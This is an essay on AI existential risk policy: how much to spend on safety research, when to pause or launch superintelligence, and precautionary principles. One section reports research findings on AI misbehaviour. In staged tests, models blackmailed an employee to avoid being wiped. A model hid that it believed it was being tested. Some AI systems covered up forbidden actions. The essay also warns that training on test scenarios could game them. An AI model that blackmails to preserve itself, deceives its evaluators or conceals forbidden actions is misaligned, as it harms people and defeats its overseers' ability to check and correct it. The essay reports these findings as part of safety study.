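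In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this idea to AI. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so he points out that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American output per head, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to roughly 6% of GDP a year. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

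This calculation ignores future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley see that as a strength, because an argument that counts everyone who might ever live can require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democratic government could not impose. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

But $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and a real programme would remove only part of it. Jones represents this with a formula for the risk δ that remains after spending x:

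δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could remove, and α measures how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. His baseline case assumes that the risk is 1%, that half of it is removable, and that society has ten years to act. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Spending is at its best level when another dollar would buy exactly a dollar's worth of safety.

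Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP every year. When he varied one assumption at a time, that figure ranged from 5.9% to 29.5%, and the highest came from a case that gave some weight to future people. He then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or the money did too little to reduce it.

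These percentages seem much too high, at least in the March 2025 version, because they fail the simple test that Jones begins with. The table compares the cost per American of his recommended spending over ten years with the value of the resulting risk reduction, at $10 million per life.

| Assumptions | Spending each year | Fall in risk | Cost per person | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
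| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 1% to 0.67% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| Risk is twice as high | 23.2% | 2% to 1.2% | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 1% to 0.93% | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| Spending is less effective | 7.2% | 1% to 0.93% | $61,000 | $7,000 |
| Spending is more effective | 12.5% | 1% to 0.57% | $106,000 | $43,000 |

In every row, people would pay far more for the extra safety than it was worth to them. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Jones sets income over the whole ten-year period to 1 but values a life at 180, its worth in years of consumption. In ten-year periods, that value would be 18. With this change, his baseline assumptions justify no spending, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

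A smaller programme could still be well worth the money. Spending 0.1% of American GDP, about $29 billion a year, would cost each person $850 over ten years. It would pay for itself if it lowered everyone's risk of death by about one in 12,000. On Jones's baseline curve, it would achieve two-fifths of that reduction. If the initial risk were 5%, it would achieve twice the reduction needed. A 5% risk is at the low end of the median answers in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites. The first few billion dollars might also do more good than his curve implies, because a small field can fund its best ideas first. But there may not be enough capable researchers to spend the money well.

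Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction by AI, even if the risk is as low as the sceptic Yann LeCun believes. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But their figure is the value of eliminating the risk entirely, which no research programme can guarantee.

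### Has the money bought any safety so far?

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies misbehaved in staged dilemmas. In one, a model reads in company emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, and some models blackmailed the employee. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how they tried to train this behaviour out of Claude.

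The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning carefully about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient method was to train the model to give good advice to people who faced ethical dilemmas themselves. This brought the rate close to zero with a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of staged dilemmas. The model also did better on a separate, broader audit, whereas training on the staged dilemmas had improved little except the test score.

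In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

These are real gains from a fairly cheap piece of research, and Anthropic used the methods in every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. But Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem" and say their audits cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in untested situations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) says he thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how a system much more capable than the people checking it would behave.

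Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has a more mixed record. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain completely how they work. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work that can improve safety within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

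Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed one of these tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One AI turns the numbers inside a model into a written description, and a second AI tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. If the second AI succeeds, the description must have captured much of the information. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was in a test but didn't say so. An auditor who could read only Claude's answers might have assumed that it would behave as well outside a test.

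The problem is also getting harder while researchers work on it. Developers can often catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning. He also says AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Safety research has produced useful results, but nobody has shown that it is catching up with capabilities.

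### Open-ended funding, milestones and stopping rules

An open-ended programme has no closing date and no agreed test of success. Its supporters argue that nobody can schedule a discovery. A researcher with a two-year grant will sensibly choose a problem that takes two years, even if a ten-year problem matters more.

The change at Anthropic supports this argument. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards work with measurable results, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. Both decisions may have been right for companies that need to monitor their models now. But if leading laboratories do less work on understanding models completely, a public fund may be the best remaining source of money for it.

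The same decisions can also support stopping rules. Two expert teams reviewed years of their own work and moved people to more promising work. A government programme with secure funding, and institutes and careers that depended on it, might have carried on anyway. Without a test of success, officials could never say whether the programme had failed, or had succeeded and a pause could end.

Milestones work well when researchers can say in advance what success would look like. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026. Even for this well-defined task, Anthropic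 warned that progress might be hard to predict. Nobody can yet write an equivalent test for whether a superintelligence would be safe.

A badly chosen milestone could do harm. If the government had paid Anthropic to reduce Claude's misbehaviour in the staged dilemmas, the company could have collected the money by training Claude on similar dilemmas, without changing its behaviour much elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect. An independent body should therefore write the tests and keep them secret from the researchers it is paying.

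The government can combine the two approaches by promising long-term money to the field but not to any particular method. It might guarantee a budget for 15 years, to protect researchers from a change of government, and have outside experts review each line of research every three years. The experts could close a line that had stopped producing anything useful and give its money to another.

### Faster capabilities and a convenient excuse

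Safety research can make AI more capable. The technique of rewarding a model for answers that people prefer came partly from alignment research, and it helped turn erratic text generators into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. Safety research also affects deployment indirectly, because a company that trusts its model more will release it sooner and give it more authority.

Public funders can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by favouring research with less commercial value, such as ways to detect a hidden loyalty or contain a hostile system. Gan notes that outsiders can tell fairly easily whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but much less easily whether an experiment is about safety or capabilities. A company that had to devote a fifth of its compute to safety would be tempted to relabel some of its ordinary research as safety work.

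Funding could also give politicians an excuse not to regulate. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project equals about 80 minutes of its planned spending on compute, so any goodwill it earned cost the company very little. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on the companies' cooperation. A larger budget would let the institute run better tests, but a company could still refuse to take part or ignore the results.

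Research can also make regulation easier, because a government cannot require a safety test that nobody has invented. The greater danger is that companies won't adopt an effective precaution because it is slow or expensive. Anthropic readily adopted the training methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, which cost little and made its products better. Companies would probably not adopt a precaution that delayed every new model by six months unless the law required it, for the same reason that they skip tests when they are racing competitors.

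### When research can replace a pause

Safety research can substitute for a pause if it produces an adequate safety method before dangerous systems arrive and companies then use it. Otherwise, a pause would give researchers more time, and their results could allow it to end.

Gan's economic model gives a rough idea of what safety research might achieve without a slowdown. It covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. The company in the model starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety research. If extra compute for safety comes from the customers' share, they get poorer service but AI advances on schedule. If it comes from capability research, AI advances more slowly. Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of compute, so moving ten percentage points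 from capabilities to safety would triple the safety share and slow capability research by only about 11%.

Gan then looked for the best plan that would deprive customers of the equivalent of about two months' service. Taking the compute from customers, and using more of it for safety early, reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial chance was 25%, it fell to 14%. Plans that also slowed capability research reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

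At that budget, research can almost fully replace a modest slowdown. But the inputs are judgements about a scenario, and somebody who accepted the 75% figure would hardly be satisfied with 51%. Slowing down becomes more worthwhile in the model if society will accept larger costs, or if safety knowledge grows mainly with time instead of compute. However, it also exposes people to each dangerous AI model for longer.

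A long pause could hold back safety research. Some safety problems become serious only in more capable models, as the shift towards reasoning that models don't write out did, and researchers limited to existing models might run out of things to learn. A pause helps most while there is still plenty of safety work to do on existing models, as there clearly is at the end of 2026.

Safety research is a much poorer substitute for a takeover when the aim is to limit private power. A perfectly aligned AI would do what its owner wanted, so successful research could make a few executives even more powerful. Tools that expose an AI's hidden loyalties would help, but only if someone outside the company had the right to use them.

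A government could also fund safety research by taxing the AI industry. Jones ends his paper by asking whether to tax the specialised chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety. The industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so a 1% tax on it would raise almost $10 billion, about 60 times the AI Security Institute's £120 million. A tax that small would barely slow the companies down, but a government that wanted to slow them could set a higher rate.

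## Do the expected benefits of continuing outweigh the risk of catastrophe?

Stopping AI development might save people from a catastrophe, but it would also deny them the benefits more advanced AI could have brought, such as cures, cheaper goods and new science. In a simple model of this choice, life without more advanced AI is worth 1, life with it is worth 1 + b, and going ahead carries a risk p of losing everything, which is worth 0. The expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)(1 + b), which is better than stopping only if p is below b/(1 + b).

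If AI would make life 50% better, b is 0.5 and the highest acceptable risk is 33%. If AI would make life only 5% better, the highest acceptable risk is about 5%. Two people who agree that the risk is 10% may therefore disagree about whether to continue, because one expects AI to improve life more than the other does.

### Why longer lives justify more risk than riches

Forecasts of AI's benefits are often about economic growth, but becoming ten times richer does not usually make someone's life ten times better. Charles Jones, who also built the model of safety spending, centres his analysis on this point in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

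In the 2023 working paper version, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, a figure that Jones admits he made up. He estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, six times what that person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss equal to 6% of a year's consumption (1% times six) and a gain of 10%, so society should keep running it. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12% and society should stop immediately.

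As people become richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra money. How soon they should stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction and γ at 1, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33% total risk of extinction. With γ at 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

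The difference is this large because well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2. A year of life is worth 6 at today's level of consumption, 6.5 at twice that level, and never more than 7, however rich a person becomes.

Jones also considers a one-off risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. He assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for various benefits.

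| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption and lives twice as long | 95% | 30% | 27% |

In the one-step gamble, a cut-off of 35% corresponds to a b of about 0.5, and a cut-off of 4.9% to a b of about 0.05. Both cut-offs assume the same forecast of 10% growth, so people can agree about what AI will do and still disagree about b by a factor of ten. Jones leans towards the higher values of γ because he finds it unappealing that, at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

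Longer lives change the result because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. Longer lives are also easier to compare with extinction, since both affect a person's chance of being alive next year. When γ is 2, doubling lifespans raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, while replacing 10% growth with infinite riches raises it only to 7.1%. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on AI's ability to extend lives through medicine, because an AI that only made people richer would justify very little risk.

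### How much is a delay worth?

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. If b is 0.5 and a delay would reduce the risk from 10% to 5%, the expected value of going ahead now is 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35, and the expected value of going ahead later is 0.95 × 1.5, or 1.425, before subtracting any loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore better if that loss is less than 0.075, or 7.5% of the baseline. In general, waiting is better if the fall in risk multiplied by (1 + b) is greater than the loss from delay.

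If the baseline is 40 more years of ordinary life, 7.5% of it is three years. The longest worthwhile delay can be longer than that, because people go on living while they wait. If AI would make each remaining year 50% better without adding more years, people would lose only that improvement during the delay, so waiting up to about seven years would be worthwhile. The case for waiting is weaker if AI would also have saved people who die during the delay.

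Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's framework in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a 2024 forum post. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases after all.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced many people to the idea that superintelligence could be dangerous, but his recent work emphasises the danger of waiting too long for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that AI development is like risky surgery for a fatal disease, not Russian roulette, because everyone alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

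Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now then gives a higher life expectancy than never launching if the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, the same as in the one-step gamble with b at 0.5.

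He then allows for a delay in which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Until the launch, everybody has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. People should wait as long as the falling risk of catastrophe adds more to their life expectancy than the risk of dying during the wait takes away. The second column of the table shows the level of risk at which, according to his formula, they should stop waiting.

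| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research progresses slowly, the model therefore implies that launching is better even at a much higher risk of catastrophe, because more people would die of other causes during a delay than the research would save. This follows from the model's assumptions, but it conflicts with the view that slow progress on alignment is a reason to stop.

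The results are also sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years, because distant centuries of life count for little. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately. If, in addition, extra years are worth less as lives get longer, the best wait is a little over four years.

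Bostrom expects a pause to be most valuable after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, where AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan would be to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

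The advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause depends on being able to pause at the right moment. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead well before the pause ended. If nobody can arrange the pause, hurrying only gives up years of safety research that could have been done before AGI arrived.

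He also says that his analysis does not support any particular policy, which readers may miss. Anthropic's Jack Clark put the paper under a headline that ended "so we should go for it" in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026).

### How many people would die during a delay?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom uses this figure to show that delay also leads to deaths. But 62 million is only about 0.75% of the people alive, whereas in his model 2.5% die each year. The higher rate comes from using a constant yearly risk of death with an average of 40 years of remaining life. Most people die when they are old, so the model overstates deaths during a short wait more than threefold.

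Using the real death rate corrects this. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months, and people would launch when the risk was about 7% instead of 19%. There is still a case for some urgency, but a much weaker one for hurrying.

The real death rate also gives a simple test for any delay. If superintelligence would cure everything, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of the population. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Slow clinical trials would not reduce the number of deaths from the delay, because the cures would still arrive a year later.

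A delay would do less harm if AI would cure only some diseases, or if cures came from other sources. Bostrom suggests that waiting 50 years might be reasonable if other research were about to slow ageing by 90%, because most people alive now could expect to survive the wait. Less general AI might produce such a breakthrough, though he doubts that it would reduce death rates quickly.

### Do future generations count?

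Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent anyone from being born afterwards. If those future lives count, a catastrophe is far worse than Bostrom's calculation implies, while a delay of a few years would do future people very little harm. He made this argument himself in 2003, concluding that even a very long delay could be justified if it made extinction less likely.

If future people count, deaths from old age matter little to the decision to wait, because new generations replace the old. The main danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that background danger against the danger of launching AI. If the background danger is one in 1,000 each year, the risk from AI starts at 20%, and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, the best wait is about 29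 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warns that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more risk.

Future generations can change the answer even if people give them less weight than themselves. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, this lengthened the best wait before launch from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy for the people making the sacrifice fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%.

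Jones finds that caring more about the future can also strengthen the case for continuing AI development. If AI brings infinite riches but not longer lives, and γ is 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The 91% figure partly reflects his assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%. Both the 91% and 50% figures also assume that nobody would ever discover how to double lifespans without taking the risk. If medicine would do so anyway in a century or two, most future generations would live just as long without it.

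Critics of the long-term view object to how little weight it gives to harm to people alive now. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a forum post, describes an argument in which shorter lives and avoidable suffering today are negligible compared with the chance of saving all future generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also disputes the idea that the possibility of extinction means AI can't be judged with the standard tools used for other policies.

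It is unclear how much most people care about humanity's survival. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. Both can be right, since people may care a lot about humanity's survival without thinking about it when they plan a family. A government can give that concern some weight without a theory of population ethics.

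### Who gains, and who bears the risk?

The level of risk worth accepting varies from person to person, which an average hides. Suppose AI would give everyone 20 extra years. Someone with ten years left would triple their remaining life and could rationally accept a risk of up to 67%. Someone with 60 years left would extend theirs by a third and should accept no more than 25%.

Jones notes that people in poor countries also have more reason to take the risk, because they would gain more from growth than the rich. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed AI launch and are less able to wait for a safer one.

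The argument for risking catastrophe in return for longer lives requires the benefits to reach the people who bear the risk. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received 1,400-year lives, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, which would justify a risk of roughly one in 80,000. The executives who decide when to launch are mostly rich already and would gain profit and fame that nobody else would share, so their willingness to take a risk is poor evidence that other people should accept it.

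In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the people at risk have not been asked. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. They may care about their grandchildren, or about humanity's survival, in ways that a count of life-years misses. Bostrom replies in part that younger people also worry about their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, which answers the point about families but leaves the objection about consent unanswered.

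Another critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined a treatment that would extend the lives of 3% of humanity and kill everyone else. If only life expectancy counts, this is as good as a 3% chance that everyone gets the treatment and a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the treatment monstrous, and for anyone who cares about the future the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom answered that 97% was the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, not a risk he recommended taking. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a risky technology to develop. The example is still a good reason to think that higher average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

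### What if a delay does not reduce the risk?

All these calculations assume that time makes AI safer. Safety research has produced gains, but a pause can do harm by moving the work to less careful developers or letting companies stockpile chips. Bostrom adds that a pause might exempt national-security work, which would push AI development into the military. A premature pause might also discredit the idea, so that nobody would agree to another when it would be more useful.

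A delay is worth less if it might fail. Suppose a pause has a 60% chance of cutting the risk from 10% to 5%, and a 40% chance of raising it to 14% because a reckless rival takes the lead. The expected fall in risk is only 1.4 percentage points. With b at 0.5, the pause is worth about 2% of the baseline instead of 7.5%. Two people who agree on today's risk and on the benefits of AI can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one thinks alignment is improving quickly and the other thinks rivals will cheat. It is also hard for a government to know how confident to be in any of these probabilities.

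Bostrom thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which the leading company uses up some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also continue after it was no longer needed. A global ban would be the most likely to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere. If the leading American and Chinese projects were level, Bostrom suggests that both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their main data centres were idle.

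### A ban, a slowdown and a takeover

A permanent ban gives up the improvement b for good, so the one-step gamble applies to it almost directly. Here b is the extra benefit of superintelligence over whatever AI the ban allows. If existing models and specialised medical systems could deliver most of the benefits, b might be 0.1 instead of 0.5, and a ban would be justified above a risk of about 9% instead of 33%. The benefit lost therefore depends on which AI the law allows. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would exempt specialised research, while the Sanders-Casar pause could stop a large medical model.

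A ban would also leave some risk. Suppose the risk of continuing is 40% and b is 0.5, so that continuing is worth 0.9 and a perfectly enforced ban is worth 1. If secret projects still carried a 15% chance of catastrophe, the ban would be worth only 0.85, and continuing would be better. This leaves out any benefit from a successful secret project, but it shows why even people who think the risk is very high need a ban to be well enforced.

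A ban that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe is a delay of unknown length. Bostrom worries that it might never end. If the people in charge are usually neither old nor sick, each successive group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

A slowdown keeps more of the benefits. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, would delay superintelligence by ten years while less powerful systems continued to improve. Even if those systems prevented no deaths and superintelligence would have prevented all of them, about 7.5% of today's population would die because of the delay. To save more lives than that, the slowdown would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and thinks ten years could halve it would expect a reduction of 25 points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could justify the slowdown only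 if they also gave weight to future generations or expected medicine to improve during the delay.

Nationalisation need not delay AI development, because a state project could move as fast as the companies did, or faster. Deaths from postponed medicine are therefore not an objection to state ownership itself. Compensating shareholders is mainly a transfer from taxpayers rather than a loss to society. The case for or against nationalisation depends on whether it changes the risk of catastrophe, the size of the benefits or who receives them.

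If private development carries a 10% risk and b is 0.5, it is worth 1.35. A state project that cut the risk to 8% without reducing the benefits would be worth 1.38. That small gain would disappear if state control reduced the improvement in people's lives from 50% to just under 47%. Thierer warns that state control would slow innovation, and even a slight slowdown could outweigh the reduction in risk.

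The danger of tyranny could also change the result. In the one-step gamble, losing everything is the worst outcome, but in the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader argued that lasting servitude to whoever controlled the AI would be worse than death. If people thought such a life was as bad as ordinary life is good, they would count it as −1. An extra chance of just over 1% that the state project ended that way would then cancel its safety advantage. The same arithmetic would favour a state takeover if private owners were more likely to become tyrants.

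## When does precaution justify acting before there is proof?

Cost-benefit calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable one for superintelligence. The precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", is meant to help in such cases. Its supporters point to substances such as asbestos, whose dangers regulators often ignored until they were proved, when it was too late to prevent much of the harm (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). But the principle has many versions, ranging from ones that barely constrain a government to ones that would stop most new technologies.

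### Damage, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson identified three parts that every version of the precautionary principle shares, as *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains. The damage condition specifies the harm that matters. The knowledge condition sets how much anyone must know about the link between an activity and that harm. The remedy is the response, which could be anything from paying for research to stopping the activity.

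The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out only uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing, so a government that does nothing for another reason, such as cost, still complies.

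A group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under this version, people should take precautions against any threat to health or the environment, and whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof. Read strictly, it forbids an activity until someone proves that activity safe. Most defenders ask for proof up to some threshold rather than certainty. Even that may be impossible for superintelligence if Dean Ball is right that nobody can show it is safe without building it.

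| Rule or proposal | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty | Cost-effective measures without delay |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Tests show advanced cyber abilities | Voluntary early access for the government |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
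| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Harm from superintelligence | No scientific consensus that it is safe | A ban until there is consensus and public support |
| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | Harm from superintelligence | No further finding needed | A permanent ban |

The Statement on Superintelligence is a strong precautionary rule because it forbids developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Sanders-Casar ban goes beyond the strict reading of Wingspread, since no proof of safety would lift it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies the same burden of proof to individual products. He wants developers to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they release it.

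People can support a drastic remedy without accepting a low standard of evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2026), calls catastrophe the "most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Anyone who accepts that can justify a ban by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, without a precautionary principle. The principle matters to people who think the danger is real but can't say how likely it is.

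The hardest part of a precautionary rule to write is the knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence of a danger is needed before the rule applies. If it requires very little, any imaginable danger triggers the remedy, and if it requires too much, the rule no longer covers the uncertain cases it was written for. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a similar problem in deciding whether to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. For example, a rule that applies from a 10% probability of sentience is little help if the best estimate is "somewhere between 1% and 40%".

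### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. Such a rule would forbid building superintelligence because it might kill everyone, but would also forbid stopping its development because it might cure diseases that will otherwise kill millions of people.

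Defenders reply that few people hold the version he attacks. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel looked at cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that in many of them, governments had not regulated anything. Where they had, the rules were mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. Delay had often led to serious and lasting harm.

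Steel's history is a good argument for disclosure rules and safety tests, and perhaps for a short pause. It is a much weaker argument for nationalising an industry or permanently banning a technology, because these measures are broad and hard to reverse.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends a limited form of precaution, which calls for guarding against the worst outcome when that outcome would be catastrophic. Sunstein argues partly that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much even a small chance of a huge loss matters, and that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. He also thinks officials should treat a danger of unknown probability differently from one whose probability they can measure. These arguments apply to AI, but they do not settle how large a sacrifice would be justified to prevent a catastrophe.

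### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is a more exact rule for choosing without probabilities: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a 2006 example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings you either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose B because its worst outcome, the slap, is better than a bullet.

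As a general rule maximin is far too timid, since it would give up any gain, however large, to make the worst case slightly better. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
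- The threats are realistic.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether AI is such a case. He sees no good basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he also thinks that complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can usually give at least a range.

A government can sometimes decide whether to act when it knows only a range for the risk. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is between 5% and 50%. If superintelligence would make life 4% better, even a 5% risk is too high and the government should stop. If it would make life three times as good, even a 50% risk is worth taking on an expected-value calculation. The government needs a rule for uncertainty only when the benefits lie between these extremes. Some people would give extra weight to the worst case even if they knew the exact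 probability. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates this aversion to risk from pessimism about unknown probabilities. Better forecasts would weaken only the second reason for caution.

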